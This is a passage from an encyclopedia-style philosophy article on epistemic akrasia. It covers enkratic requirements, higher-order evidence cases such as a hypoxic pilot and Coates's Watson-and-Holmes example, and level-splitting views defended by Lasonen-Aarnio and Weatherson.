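# Epistemic akrasia, the enkratic requirement and level-splitting views

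## Believing something while doubting that your evidence supports it

Epistemic akrasia is holding a belief while also believing that the belief is irrational or that one's evidence does not support it. A forecaster who thinks "AI catastrophe is likely, but my evidence probably does not support that" is mildly akratic. The term comes from ethics, where *akrasia*, Greek for a lack of self-control, is used for weakness of will, a tendency to act against one's own better judgment, as Andersen notes in *Logical Akrasia* (2024). Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, have extended it to people who believe against their own judgment of what they should believe. Many of them hold that rationality forbids epistemic akrasia, and they call this rule an enkratic requirement, "enkratic" being the opposite of "akratic". Their opponents think that a fully rational person can be akratic,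 because the same evidence can support a claim and also support doubting that it supports that claim.

The forecaster's sentence does not contradict itself, provided that "likely" expresses her own confidence. If it meant "probable given my evidence", the second half would retract the first. Her confidence could be high while her evidence is too weak to justify it, as often happens. But it is odd for her to accept both at once. If someone asked her why she thinks catastrophe likely, she would have to point to her evidence, which she has just described as probably not good enough. Philosophers often compare such remarks with "it is raining, but I don't believe it", which may well be true of a person but still sounds absurd when she says it.

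The forecaster's doubt differs from the doubt in "AI catastrophe is likely, but I might be wrong". Anyone whose credence in a claim (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is below 1 already allows that the claim may be false. A doctor whose credence in an infection is 0.8 expects to be wrong in about one such case in five, even if she finds no fault in how she read the test results. Her credence of 0.8 already expresses her doubt about whether the patient is infected. The forecaster doubts whether her evidence supports her confidence, and no credence in catastrophe, high or low, expresses that doubt.

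Christensen argues in *Epistemic Akrasia* that a reason to think a belief irrational is usually also a reason to think it false, because for most beliefs in most situations it is reasonable to expect rational beliefs to be accurate. On his account, the tension between believing something and doubting that your evidence supports it disappears when you have good reason to expect rationality and accuracy to diverge. Luzon (2024), in *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions*, also appeals to truth but concludes that akratic belief is never permissible. Defenders of this ban usually point to the strange things an akratic person would say and do, but Luzon thinks this does not explain what is wrong with the belief itself. Luzon finds the fault in the connection between truth and a belief's good standing.

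### Beliefs, credences and degrees of self-doubt

*The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio 2021) counts a person as akratic in outright belief if she either believes something while believing that rationality forbids her to believe it, or lacks a belief while believing that rationality forbids her to lack it. A juror who accepts that she ought to think the defendant guilty, but does not think so, is akratic in the second way. If an akratic person's belief is rational, then her further belief that rationality forbids it is false. So a person can be rationally akratic only if it is possible to be rational and mistaken about what rationality demands.

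Christensen formulates, in order to reject it, a version for credences on which the most rational response to a situation never combines a high credence in a claim with a high credence that this high credence is irrational. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, generalises further to any attitude a person can take to a claim, whether believing it, disbelieving it, suspending judgment on it or giving it some exact credence. On her formulation, someone is akratic if they have a credence of 0.9 in rain and believe that rationality rules out exactly that credence.

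Self-doubt also varies in strength. Suppose a man's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8. He may believe outright that his evidence does not support 0.8. He may think only that it probably does not, for example by having a credence of 0.6 that 0.8 is too high. Or he may estimate that the credence his evidence supports is lower than 0.8, where the estimate is an average of the credences he thinks it might support, weighted by how probable he considers each one.

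The forecaster is under the most pressure if he flatly believes that his view is irrational. Hawthorne and his co-authors observe that someone who merely suspects that her belief is irrational can sensibly keep it while she checks her reasoning, whereas someone who flatly asserts that it is irrational presents the question as settled. The forecaster's "probably" falls between suspicion and flat assertion. A more radical state than any of these is believing a claim while also believing that your evidence supports its opposite. Someone in that state has to regard her evidence as misleading, because she thinks it supports something false.

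A person can think that his credence is probably right even though it differs from his estimate of the credence his evidence supports. Suppose the man is 70% confident that his evidence supports his credence of 0.8 and 30% confident that it supports only 0.2. His estimate of the supported credence is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A credence can also match the estimate when the person is certain that her evidence doesn't support it. Lasonen-Aarnio describes a person who is sure that her evidence makes a claim either likely or unlikely but has no idea which. If the candidates are 0.9 and 0.1, her estimate is 0.5, and suspending judgment with a credence of about 0.5 looks sensible, even though she is certain that her evidence doesn't support 0.5.

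Lasonen-Aarnio gives a similar example for outright belief. Suppose a credence of 0.9 is enough for belief, and someone is 90% confident that the rational credence in a claim is 0.89 and 10% confident that it is 0.99. Her estimate of the rational credence is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.9. If her credence should equal her estimate, she should believe the claim while thinking it 90% likely that the rational credence is just too low for belief. The usual rule tying credence to the estimate is Rational Reflection, which says that, given that the rational credence in a claim is *n*, yours should be *n*. Such a rule can require a state that is forbidden by a ban on believing what you think it is irrational to believe, so a defender of enkratic requirements has to choose between them.

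### "Unsupported" and "impermissible"

"My evidence does not support this" describes how evidence relates to a claim, while "I ought not to believe this" evaluates the believer. Epistemologists often treat the two as interchangeable. Silva (2017), in *Explaining Enkratic Asymmetries*, argues that they should not, and formulates a separate requirement for each. His evidential principle makes it irrational to believe that your total evidence strongly supports a claim while not believing the claim. His normative principle makes it irrational to believe that you are rationally required to believe a claim while not believing it. Both principles concern a missing belief, whereas the forecaster's problem is a belief she has, but each has a counterpart that applies to her case.

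Silva's plainest counterexample to the evidential principle is a detective, Sherlock, fifteen minutes into a murder inquiry. Smith's fingerprints are on the weapon, he had a motive and had repeatedly threatened the victim, and a video shows him entering the building shortly before the killing. Sherlock recognises that this is very strong evidence of Smith's guilt, as strong as he would usually have after days of work. He still withholds belief, because he knows that further investigation sometimes overturns an early case and that a policy of waiting leads to fewer errors. This seems reasonable, but it violates the evidential principle. Sherlock still satisfies the normative principle, because he does not think he is required to believe in Smith's guilt yet.

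A stranger example has the same structure. Bob considers the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". If he believed it, it would be false, so he suspends judgment. An infallible brain scanner then shows that he does not believe it, which gives him conclusive evidence that it is true. He still does well not to believe it, and he has no reason to think that he must believe it.

Some readers will be suspicious of Bob's case because it involves self-reference. A weakness of Sherlock's case is that it requires outright belief to be more than high credence. If belief is just credence above some threshold, then, as Silva acknowledges, Sherlock can withhold belief only if his evidence does not rationally raise his credence that far. Silva also limits his argument to outright belief, so it does not settle how the two principles compare for credences.

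Sherlock's case does not help the forecaster much either, because it shows that strong evidence may fail to compel belief, whereas she believes on evidence she thinks is too weak. The step from "unsupported" to "impermissible" depends on evidentialism, the view that a belief or credence is rational when it matches the support one's total evidence gives it. On Lasonen-Aarnio's formulation, an attitude to a claim is permissible if and only if it tracks how probable the evidence makes the claim. If the evidence makes a claim 0.9 probable, a credence of 0.9, and perhaps anything close to it, is permissible. The "only if" lets the forecaster move from thinking her belief is unsupported to thinking it is impermissible.

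A person who rejects evidentialism can believe something while thinking that her evidence does not support it, and still deny that she ought not to believe it. She might hold that loyalty permits her to believe in a friend's innocence beyond what the evidence warrants. She would then violate an evidential requirement but not a normative one. This difference matters when reading defences of the ban on epistemic akrasia. Grajner and Schmidt's *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*, for example, defends the ban in evidential form, on which one may not believe a claim on the basis of one's lower-level evidence while believing that this evidence does not support doing so.

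### A requirement on the combination

Enkratic requirements usually have wide scope, meaning that they apply to a whole conditional. In Lasonen-Aarnio's formulation, rationality requires that if a person believes that rationality forbids an attitude, then she does not have that attitude. She can comply by giving up either the attitude or her belief that it is forbidden. The requirement does not specify which, much as a ban on contradictory beliefs does not specify which belief to abandon.

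A narrow-scope rule, which would require anyone who believes an attitude irrational to drop that attitude, would be harsher and less plausible. Suppose an engineer has excellent evidence that a bridge is safe, but an astrologer persuades her that her belief in its safety is irrational. The narrow rule would require her to stop believing the bridge is safe, whereas the wide one would let her reject the astrologer's claim instead, which is plainly the better response. Similarly, an enkratic requirement alone does not require the forecaster to think catastrophe less likely, because she could also satisfy it by concluding that her evidence supports her view after all. Which she should do depends on her evidence.

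The wide-scope requirement leaves less freedom than it first appears to. Standard deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, contains an axiom known as K, which says that if you are required to make "if A then B" true, and you are required to make A true, then you are required to make B true. Suppose someone's evidence is so strong that rationality requires her to believe that some attitude is forbidden to her. She can't rationally give up that belief, so the wide-scope requirement and K together require her to give up the attitude. Lasonen-Aarnio points out that a rationally required belief about what rationality forbids is therefore always true. Anyone who thinks that evidence can sometimes demand a false belief on this subject has to reject either the enkratic requirement or K. John Broome rejects K, but Lasonen-Aarnio finds his argument unpersuasive and rejects the requirement instead.

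### The pilot and the altimeter

Much of the debate relies on one kind of example, in which a person reasons well and then gets good but misleading reason to think that she reasoned badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps together support one answer to degree 0.99, and she has to work out which. She correctly calculates that she has enough. Then she checks her altitude, which puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this height get them right only half the time.

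The gauges, dials and maps give Aisha first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether she has enough fuel. What she knows about the altitude is higher-order evidence, which bears on what her evidence supports or on how well she has judged it. It has no direct bearing on the fuel, because the amount in the tank doesn't depend on whether she is short of oxygen. People can also get higher-order evidence by learning that they are tired, drugged or biased, or that an equally careful and well-informed person has reached the opposite conclusion.

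Aisha's evidence about the altitude also works differently from evidence that discredits a source. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall, you lose your reason to think the wall is red. As Richard Feldman pointed out, you can still see that the wall's appearance supported that belief before you knew about the lamp, and that you responded to it properly. Aisha cannot say the same about her calculation, because the altitude makes her doubt whether the dials and maps ever supported her answer. Her reason for doubt also applies only to her, since her being at altitude gives a colleague reading the same figures on the ground no reason to distrust his arithmetic.

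On one view, called the steadfast view, she should keep both her belief about the fuel and her belief that it is rational, because she judged the evidence correctly. Michael Titelbaum defends a position close to this one and argues for it from the irrationality of akrasia. Declan Smithies holds that an ideally rational person would always be certain of what her evidence supports. The steadfast pilot is not akratic, since her two beliefs agree, but she looks dogmatic. She seems to reason that she must be immune to hypoxia because she got the right answer, when whether she got the right answer is what is in doubt.

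Those passengers would probably want her to become much less confident that she has enough fuel. Epistemologists call this effect higher-order defeat, in which higher-order evidence makes a belief no longer rational. If there is a 50% chance that her instruments support "enough" to degree 0.99, and a 50% chance that they support "not enough" to the same degree, her estimate of the supported credence in "enough" is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. This suggests that her confidence should drop to 0.5, and setting her credence by her expected reliability would give the same figure. One can accept that she should lower her confidence without accepting a general ban on akrasia. Christensen describes a medical resident, Anya, who has been awake for 30 hours and has a record of miscalculating doses when tired. He thinks she should lose confidence in her dose because the errors she tends to make lead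 to wrong doses, but he still defends akratic belief in other situations.

If Aisha lowers her confidence, she must set aside evidence that she still has. Suppose her instrument readings logically entail that she has enough fuel. Learning her altitude removes none of that evidence, so her total evidence still entails it, and a very plausible rule is to believe what your evidence entails. One could add an exception for cases of self-doubt, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lasonen-Aarnio argued in 2014 that the amended rule is as open to doubt as the original. Either the exceptions go on forever or some rule is immune to higher-order doubt, and if any rule can be immune, it is unclear why the original could not have been. Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield have both pointed to another oddity, which is that giving way to higher-order evidence predictably leads someone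 who reasons perfectly away from the truth, as when Aisha, who has enough fuel, lowers her confidence from 0.99 to 0.5.

Level-splitting views take both bodies of evidence into account. Aisha stays confident that she has enough fuel, because her instruments support that, and she also comes to believe that her evidence probably does not support it, because her altitude supports that. This leaves her in the state that enkratic requirements forbid. Allen Coates, Timothy Williamson, Ralph Wedgwood, Brian Weatherson and Lasonen-Aarnio have all defended views of this type. Lasonen-Aarnio holds that a person's total evidence sometimes supports both the claim and the doubt, and that rationality then permits the person to hold both. She does not think that evidence divides neatly into two piles, each irrelevant to the other's question, since the fact that you have evidence for a claim is generally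 relevant to whether the claim is true.

Christensen has argued that no response to a case like Aisha's is fully rational. She is required both to believe what her evidence entails and to revise her beliefs in light of what she learns about her own reliability, and she cannot do both. He still thinks that lowering her confidence is her best option. Accepting a dilemma explains why each of the other answers seems to leave something out. But anyone who accepts it must also explain what makes one response best when every response breaks a requirement. Nicholas Leonard, who agrees that the requirements conflict, argues instead that it is indeterminate what Aisha should believe.

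## How one body of evidence can support both a belief and doubt about it

Defenders of level-splitting deny that someone in Aisha's position has to break a rational requirement. To show this, they need a case in which it is reasonable both to hold a belief and to judge that belief irrational. The usual examples of akrasia don't provide one, because the people in them are responding to something other than evidence. One person trusts a charismatic speaker he knows to be unreliable, and another believes a relative's protests of innocence despite strong evidence of guilt. Coates's *Rational Epistemic Akrasia* describes a case in which evidence alone produces the akrasia.

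### Watson and the butler

Watson is an apprentice to Holmes, a master detective. Holmes takes him to crime scenes, where Watson examines the evidence, draws a conclusion and explains how he reached it. Holmes then tells him whether the conclusion is rational or irrational, but never whether it is true. Holmes may call a conclusion irrational even when he has drawn the same one himself, because Watson reached it by bad reasoning. Watson knows this, so he can't infer from "irrational" that Holmes thinks him wrong about the crime, or even that Holmes thinks the evidence too weak. Holmes deliberately withholds his own view because Watson would learn less if he knew it.

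Watson reasons well from the evidence at a crime scene and concludes that the butler is guilty. Holmes tells him only that this conclusion is irrational. Holmes is mistaken this time, but he is so rarely wrong about such things that Watson has very good reason to accept his verdict. Watson accepts it and still believes that the butler did it. If asked why, he might give excellent reasons while saying that they are bad. The evidence at the scene justifies his belief, and Holmes's authority justifies his judgment that the belief is irrational, so Watson is akratic without having responded badly to any of his evidence.

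Holmes is better than Watson at finding errors, and Coates adds that whenever Holmes has given such a verdict before, he has been able to show a mistake that Watson had missed. So Watson should expect to find nothing wrong when he goes over his reasoning, whether or not he has made a mistake. Finding nothing wrong is therefore not a good reason for him to reject the verdict.

Coates generalizes from the case, arguing that evidence about whether a belief is rational can mislead, as any other evidence can. When it does, a person can have sufficient evidence for a claim and also sufficient evidence that it is irrational for her to believe it. For example, you might believe, on good evidence, that someone you love is innocent of a crime, and then remember how often you have engaged in wishful thinking in similar circumstances. Your record gives you reason to judge that your belief is irrational,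 although this time the belief rests on good evidence.

This explanation works only if Holmes's verdict doesn't weaken the case against the butler. Coates argues that it doesn't, because there are very many ways to hold a true belief irrationally, so a belief's irrationality is hardly evidence that it is false. But conclusions that people reach by bad reasoning are presumably true less often than those they reach by good reasoning. Suppose that 90% of the conclusions Holmes calls rational are true, but only 50% of those he calls irrational. A bookmaker who knew only the verdicts would offer different odds on the two kinds. Watson knows more than the bookmaker, since he has seen the crime scene, but he can use that extra knowledge only by relying on the reasoning that Holmes has criticised.

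Coates also argues that the verdict could not make Watson's belief irrational. He defines a defeater as a consideration that makes an otherwise rational belief irrational, as news of the red lamp does. Holmes's verdict is evidence that Watson's belief was irrational from the start, in which case there was nothing to defeat. So the verdict can be a defeater only if it is wrong. If Watson thinks it is right, he must think his belief was already irrational before Holmes spoke, and if he thinks it is wrong, he should think his belief was rational and still is. It would be bizarre for him to think that Holmes was wrong to call the belief irrational but made it irrational by saying so. Coates holds that a theory may count something as a defeater only if a person who encounters it could rationally regard it as one, so he concludes that Holmes's verdict is not a defeater.

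But Watson doesn't have to decide whether Holmes's verdict is right. He could think that he either reasoned badly, or reasoned well but now has strong reason to believe that he didn't, and that he shouldn't trust his conclusion in either case. He could lower his confidence on these grounds without knowing which is true. Coates's argument covers only the case where Watson has decided whether Holmes is right.

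Watson's behaviour raises another difficulty. A bet that wins him $5 if the butler is guilty and loses him $10 if not is worth taking when the probability of guilt is above two thirds, as it presumably is on the evidence from the scene. Yet Watson would seem foolish to take the bet after hearing from Holmes, which suggests that the probability has dropped. Coates replies that Watson is following a good policy, because people who refuse bets they consider irrational will probably do better in the long run, even if they sometimes miss a good one. In an example that Coates borrows from Bernard Williams, a utility company may do best to send out every bill when it is due, including a few that cost more to process than they bring in. Watson may therefore be right to refuse a bet that is in fact favourable and, for similar reasons, to abandon a belief that is in fact rational.

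This reply is consistent, but it makes the rationality of Watson's belief matter very little. He can sensibly give up the belief or refuse to act on it. The only remaining claim is that the evidence from the scene supports the belief, and many people who think Watson should become less confident would accept that too.

Coates argues that Watson isn't to blame for keeping a belief he considers irrational, and compares two people who do the right thing while believing it to be wrong. Bob means to poison an enemy and accidentally gives her a cure for her disease. Huckleberry Finn believes that he should hand over Jim, a runaway slave, to the authorities, but can't bring himself to do it because he has come to treat Jim as an equal. Following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, Coates says that Huck deserves praise because he acts for the reasons that make his action right, whereas Bob deserves blame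 because he doesn't even know what makes his own action right. Watson is like Huck, because his belief that the butler is guilty is based on the evidence that makes it rational.

Coates's case differs slightly from the forecaster's. Holmes criticises how Watson reached his conclusion, but the evidence may still point to the butler. The forecaster doubts that her evidence supports her view at all. Lasonen-Aarnio argues on more general grounds that a person's evidence can support the forecaster's kind of doubt too.

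### Four claims that cannot all be true

She presents the conflict as a paradox made up of four claims:

1. An attitude to a claim is rational if and only if it tracks how probable the person's evidence makes that claim (evidentialism).
2. Evidence can be radically misleading about what it supports.
3. If both of these are true, the enkratic requirements are false.
4. The enkratic requirements are true.

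Suppose a historian's evidence makes it likely that a letter is genuine, but also makes it likely that her evidence doesn't support this. According to evidentialism, she may believe both things. If she knows that evidentialism is true, she can infer that she shouldn't believe the letter is genuine. She is then akratic, even though all her beliefs match her evidence.

The argument assumes that the historian has some fully rational option. Someone who accepts rational dilemmas could say that the historian must respect her evidence and avoid akrasia, but cannot do both. Lasonen-Aarnio doesn't try to refute this position, but she thinks we should examine the case for the enkratic requirements closely before accepting that rationality can demand the impossible. She also sets aside the view that "ought to believe" has several senses, one tied to the evidence and another to what the evidence indicates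 about itself.

One reason to think that evidence can be misleading about itself is that people don't always know what their evidence is. On most accounts, something is part of your evidence only if you have a certain relation to it, such as knowing it, and you can have that relation without being certain that you do. In one of Lasonen-Aarnio's examples, Mosi has a single piece of evidence that makes some claim likely, but given his total evidence, it is only 50% likely that this piece is part of his evidence. It may then be only 50% likely that his evidence supports the claim, even though it does. In a reversed version, Mosi lacks the piece of evidence, but it is 50% likely that he has it.

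A person can also know exactly what her evidence is and be unsure what it supports. A juror may remember every exhibit and still not know whether they prove the defendant's guilt. Since evidence can support false claims about ordinary matters, such as who committed a crime, it is hard to see why it could not also support false claims about what evidence supports.

Someone who wants to keep both evidentialism and the enkratic requirements could claim that evidence is never very misleading about what it supports. Lasonen-Aarnio finds it hard to see what would guarantee this, and she thinks it wouldn't be enough anyway, because a person could also have misleading evidence about epistemology. Suppose evidentialism is true, but you have excellent evidence for a rival theory on which you ought to believe a claim that your evidence doesn't support. If you follow your evidence and don't believe the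 claim, you go against your own view of what you should believe. You have made no mistake about what your evidence supports, so a limit on how misleading evidence can be about support wouldn't help. One could go further and say that beliefs about rationality are rational only when true, as Clayton Littlejohn seems to, but this applies a stricter standard to them than to beliefs about anything else.

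Another proposal is that the historian's evidence permits either belief alone but not both together. Once she believes that her evidence doesn't support the letter's being genuine, that belief defeats the first. Michael Bergmann has defended something close to this. If evidentialism is true, forming the second belief must change her evidence, but it is unclear how. The new evidence can't be the fact that her evidence doesn't support the letter's being genuine, because her evidence does support it. It could be the fact that she holds the second belief, but then someone has to explain why that fact outweighs the rest of her evidence, however strong it is.

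The proposal is even less plausible for akratic people who suspend judgment. Suppose a man's evidence leaves open whether a bridge is safe but misleadingly indicates that the evidence makes it likely that the bridge is safe. He suspends judgment about the bridge but believes that his evidence supports its safety. This new belief could remove the clash by changing his evidence only if it made the bridge's safety likely, and, as Lasonen-Aarnio says, evidence is surely not so easy to acquire.

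A more popular proposal, which Lasonen-Aarnio credits to Alex Worsnip, distinguishes what a person's reasons support from what rationality requires. On this view, reasons can permit akrasia, but rationality is a matter of coherence and always forbids it. Lasonen-Aarnio objects that a person who follows her evidence perfectly would sometimes be irrational. She finds this surprising and without clear precedent, because following the evidence never leads anyone to believe both a claim and its negation, and evidence that supports a claim also supports whatever obviously follows from it.

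The lottery paradox may be a precedent, though. If a lottery has a thousand tickets and one winner, your evidence strongly supports the claim that any given ticket will lose. If high probability is enough for rational belief, you can rationally believe of every ticket that it will lose while also believing that one will win, and these beliefs can't all be true. Worsnip's supporters could cite this as another clash between evidence and coherence. Others conclude that rationality doesn't require large sets of beliefs to be consistent, which is much like Lasonen-Aarnio's conclusion about akrasia.

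She also doubts that anyone has explained what coherence is supposed to be. Worsnip suggests that incoherent attitudes can't survive a person's own serious reflection. But the details of a case can make akratic attitudes understandable from the person's own point of view. Someone might think that her reasons sometimes require her to believe against her evidence, because doing so gives her the best chance of gaining knowledge. And someone who believes two contradictory claims might think that her evidence requires her to believe both. If that doesn't excuse her, it is unclear why conflict with one's own opinions should be what makes akrasia irrational.

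Lasonen-Aarnio rejects these proposals and gives up the enkratic requirements. She thinks something is still wrong with akratic people, and explains it by the bad dispositions they display.

### Changing the theory of justification

Lasonen-Aarnio argues that nearly every theory of rational belief, not just evidentialism, faces a version of the paradox. Take any theory on which a belief is rational if it meets some condition. If false beliefs can meet that condition, then presumably so can a false belief about whether another belief meets it. Reliabilism, for instance, counts a belief as rational if a reliable process produced it. One reliable process could produce a true belief about the weather, and another, which is reliable but sometimes errs, could produce the false belief that the first is unreliable.

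Adding a condition to rule out self-doubt doesn't help either. Suppose a theory permits you to believe a claim if and only if the claim is sufficiently likely on your evidence and the probability that it isn't sufficiently likely is at most 0.5. If a claim is sufficiently likely and the second probability is 0.3, the theory permits you to believe it. But your evidence could be misleading about the second probability and make it 0.95 likely that this probability is above 0.5. If you know the theory, your evidence then makes it very likely that you have violated it by believing the claim. The belief that you have violated the theory can also meet both conditions, so the theory can permit you to believe the claim and to believe that you aren't permitted to.

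A few theories avoid this conflict. If rationality is only coherence, evidence can't conflict with it, but then a perfectly consistent conspiracy theorist may be perfectly rational. If you are permitted to believe only what you know, you are never permitted to believe falsely that one of your beliefs is forbidden, so the enkratic requirements hold trivially for outright belief. Lasonen-Aarnio is sympathetic to this second view. It doesn't give the same result for credences, because a body of true evidence can make a falsehood highly probable. Someone could therefore be rationally confident, though not certain, that she shouldn't have the credence she has.

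### The limits of defeat

Defenders of enkratic requirements could answer much of this by claiming that higher-order evidence always defeats the first-order beliefs it casts doubt on. Watson and Aisha would then have to give up their first-order beliefs, so neither would be rationally akratic. Lasonen-Aarnio's *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2013, in print 2014) argues that nobody has a satisfactory theory on which higher-order evidence always defeats these beliefs.

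Treating higher-order evidence as simply more evidence to respond to does not remove the need for a special theory of it. This is clearest when the evidence entails a claim, as Aisha's instrument readings might. If E entails *p*, then the probability of *p* is 1 given E, and still 1 given E and anything else compatible with E, including the news that she is short of oxygen. Epistemologists usually assume that people should update by conditionalising, which means adopting as their new credence the probability of the claim given everything they have learned. Someone who has learned E and conditionalises correctly will never lose confidence in *p*. Even where conditionalising does lower her credence, Lasonen-Aarnio points out, she might get evidence that a drug has made her bad at conditionalising. If higher-order evidence always defeats, this evidence would defeat even the credence she reached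 by conditionalising on it.

A theory with unlimited higher-order defeat sets two conditions for rational belief. The belief must comply with the correct rules for forming beliefs, and the believer must not have strong evidence that something went wrong when she formed it. Suppose a correct rule requires Suzy to believe a claim in her circumstances, and she does. She then gets misleading evidence that her belief is the result of a mistake. The rule still applies, because the circumstances it mentions haven't changed. But the second condition forbids the belief. If she should now suspend judgment, some correct rule must require that too, so she would have to obey two correct rules that conflict.

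One response is to add exceptions to the first rule. Such a rule might require you to believe what your senses seem to show you, unless you have reason to think that appearances are a poor guide in your situation. Suppose it seems to you to be snowing, but you have strong but misleading evidence that someone has given you a drug that makes you misjudge how things seem to you. This evidence gives you no reason to think that appearances are a poor guide to the weather, so the exception doesn't apply and the rule still requires you to believe that it is snowing. Adding an exception for evidence that you are misapplying the rule would only produce a longer rule, which you could also have evidence of misapplying.

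Alternatively, there might be a single rule that specifies the rational attitude for every possible situation, including those involving self-doubt. Such a rule, which Lasonen-Aarnio calls an Über-rule, could never conflict with another correct rule because there would be no others. She asks you to imagine reading a chart of this rule when an oracle on epistemology announces that the chart is wrong about your situation. If you should trust the oracle, the chart's recommendation seems to lose its force. A defender can leave the chart blank for such situations, but must then admit that rationality sometimes gives no answer.

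She grants that a rule of this kind may be possible, but thinks it has unwelcome consequences. Familiar rules, such as trusting your senses, would all be incorrect, since each has exceptions. The real rule probably could not be written down in finite form. Most importantly, many epistemologists think that correct rules should guide people towards true beliefs, and nobody could use this one as a guide.

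A defender of the single rule has a good reply to the last point. The correct standard of rational belief might be like a complete table of the best move in every chess position. The table would be far too large to consult, but it would still determine which moves are mistakes, and players could approximate it with rules of thumb. This reply works only for someone who is willing to separate which beliefs are rational from how a person should form them. Many people accept higher-order defeat precisely because they want a theory that gives Aisha sensible advice, and they may not want to separate the two.

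Keeping many correct rules and ranking them, so that the rule about giving up suspect beliefs outranks the rule about trusting your senses, runs into difficulty because a person can also have evidence that the ranking is wrong or that she is bad at applying it. If the ranking is immune to such evidence, it is itself a rule that covers every case, with the problems described above. If it isn't immune, she needs a second ranking that determines when to set aside the first, then a third, and so on without end. Lasonen-Aarnio admits that she has no decisive argument against an infinite series of rankings, but doubts that a finite mind could follow one.

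The same difficulty affects those who, like Christensen, accept a dilemma but think one way out of it is best. A third rule that required suspending judgment in such conflicts would be just another conflicting rule unless it carried more weight than the others, in which case the rules would be ranked.

Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that a belief can be perfectly rational even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it is not. The correct rules may recommend both believing a claim and believing that it is incorrect to believe it. She doesn't think this advice is contradictory, since having reason to think a rule is flawed is different from having reason to stop following it. She still thinks people who ignore such evidence are open to criticism.

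Her argument is against unlimited defeat. It doesn't show that higher-order evidence never defeats a belief, nor does she claim it does. A theory could survive it by holding that Aisha should lose confidence but that doubts about doubts eventually stop counting. Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, calls her case powerful but argues that some theories of higher-order defeat avoid its main argument. He thinks two further problems she raises also threaten those theories. He answers one by rejecting an assumption behind it, and the other by adding an account of what justifies withholding judgment. Such an account is a sensible place to look for an answer, because the conflict between Suzy's rules arises only if suspending judgment, like believing, needs the backing of a rule. González de Prado, in *Dispossessing Defeat*, questions a different step. He argues that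 people who become cautious because of misleading self-doubt may still be responding properly to their reasons, even when their original reasons were perfectly good.

### Averaging the doubt away

In *Epistemic akrasia and epistemic reasons*, Daoust tries to show that a person never has to choose between following her reasons and avoiding akrasia. He represents reasons as probabilities and calls a reason fallible if it supports a claim without making it certain. In his view, a person's reasons can support a false claim about what they support only if she relies on fallible reasons for that claim. Otherwise she would be certain, and right, about what her reasons support.

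Suppose that belief requires a probability of at least 0.95. You think there is a 0.96 chance that some claim has a 0.96 chance of being true, and a 0.04 chance that it has no chance of being true. You may then believe that the claim has a 0.96 chance of being true, and therefore that you have sufficient reason to believe it. But its overall probability is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0, or about 0.92, which is too low for belief, so you rightly don't believe it even though you think you have sufficient reason to.

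Daoust proposes doing the multiplication first. You can then be certain that the probability is 0.92, and you won't think you have sufficient reason to believe the claim. He argues that a layered probability can always be replaced by a single one in this way, though the result is weaker for some infinite series of layers. People can therefore always meet both demands, and he thinks a rational person would prefer to, because she can safely reason only from the single figure. He doesn't claim to have proved that akrasia is irrational. He also acknowledges that his argument depends on representing reasons as probabilities, and that other representations might not give the same result.

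The method works well when the uncertainty concerns the world. Suppose someone will draw a ball from one of two urns. There is a 0.9 chance that she will use the urn in which 90% of the balls are red, and a 0.1 chance that she will use the one with no red balls. You don't know which urn she will use, but you can be certain that your evidence supports a credence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in red.

Daoust's method is much less convincing when you are unsure what your evidence supports. If a doctor can't remember whether a manual gives the risk of a drug as 10% or 30%, she may sensibly plan for 20%. But she should not become certain that the manual gives it as 20%, because she knows that it doesn't. Daoust applies his method to Lasonen-Aarnio's example of a person who estimates the rational credence at 0.9, and concludes that she can be certain it is 0.9, even though she began by being sure that it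 was either 0.89 or 0.99.

Aisha's case has the same problem. Averaging gives her a credence of 0.5 that she has enough fuel, and she would not be akratic if she became certain that 0.5 was the right credence. But her instruments support a credence of 0.99. She would be responding correctly to her evidence only if learning her altitude had reduced that support to 0.5, which defenders of level-splitting deny.

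Daoust's argument also concerns only people who think they have sufficient reason to believe something but don't believe it. He leaves aside the forecaster's kind of akrasia, believing something while thinking one's reasons are insufficient, because he isn't convinced that it is always irrational. He suggests that the same evidence might permit more than one attitude to a claim, in which case a person could rationally believe it without thinking her reasons are sufficient.

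## Weatherson's view that correct standards bind even those who doubt them

Lasonen-Aarnio gives up the enkratic requirements because they conflict with following the evidence. Brian Weatherson also rejects them, but he starts from a general claim about standards that covers actions as well as beliefs. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), he argues that people should act and believe according to the correct standards, whether or not they accept those standards. If someone's own standards are bad, she does nothing good by living up to them and nothing wrong by violating them. He calls this view normative externalism because the standards are external to the person, in that what they require of her doesn't depend on what she thinks they are, or even on what she ought to think they are.

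According to Russell's (2020) review of *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson's main example in ethics is Robespierre, who followed his own principles when he sent people to the guillotine. If living up to your own principles mattered most, this would count heavily in Robespierre's favour. But it would have been better if he had not followed them, so Weatherson denies that hypocrisy is a vice.

A more moderate rival view is that people should follow the principles it is rational for them to accept. Weatherson replies with the example of Antoine, who believes he should kill a man for threatening to play pranks on 101 people. If a belief is rational when it fits a person's other beliefs and intuitions, Antoine's belief could be rational, and the moderate view would imply that he should kill the man. If a belief is rational only when the evidence really supports it, the moderate view relies on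 a standard Antoine may not recognise, which Weatherson says makes it a form of externalism.

Some opponents argue that we should treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. Suppose a doctor knows that one of two drugs will cure her patient and the other will kill him, but not which is which. She should give him a third drug that only relieves his symptoms, even though she knows it isn't the best one. Weatherson denies that moral uncertainty works this way. In one example, a woman's friend wants help getting an abortion, and the woman doesn't know whether abortion is as bad as murder. She could help her friend, report her to the authorities, or play safe and do neither. Weatherson says she should do whichever of the first two is right. He thinks moral ignorance leads to bad actions only in people who want to do what is right, whatever that is, and that nobody should have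 this motive.

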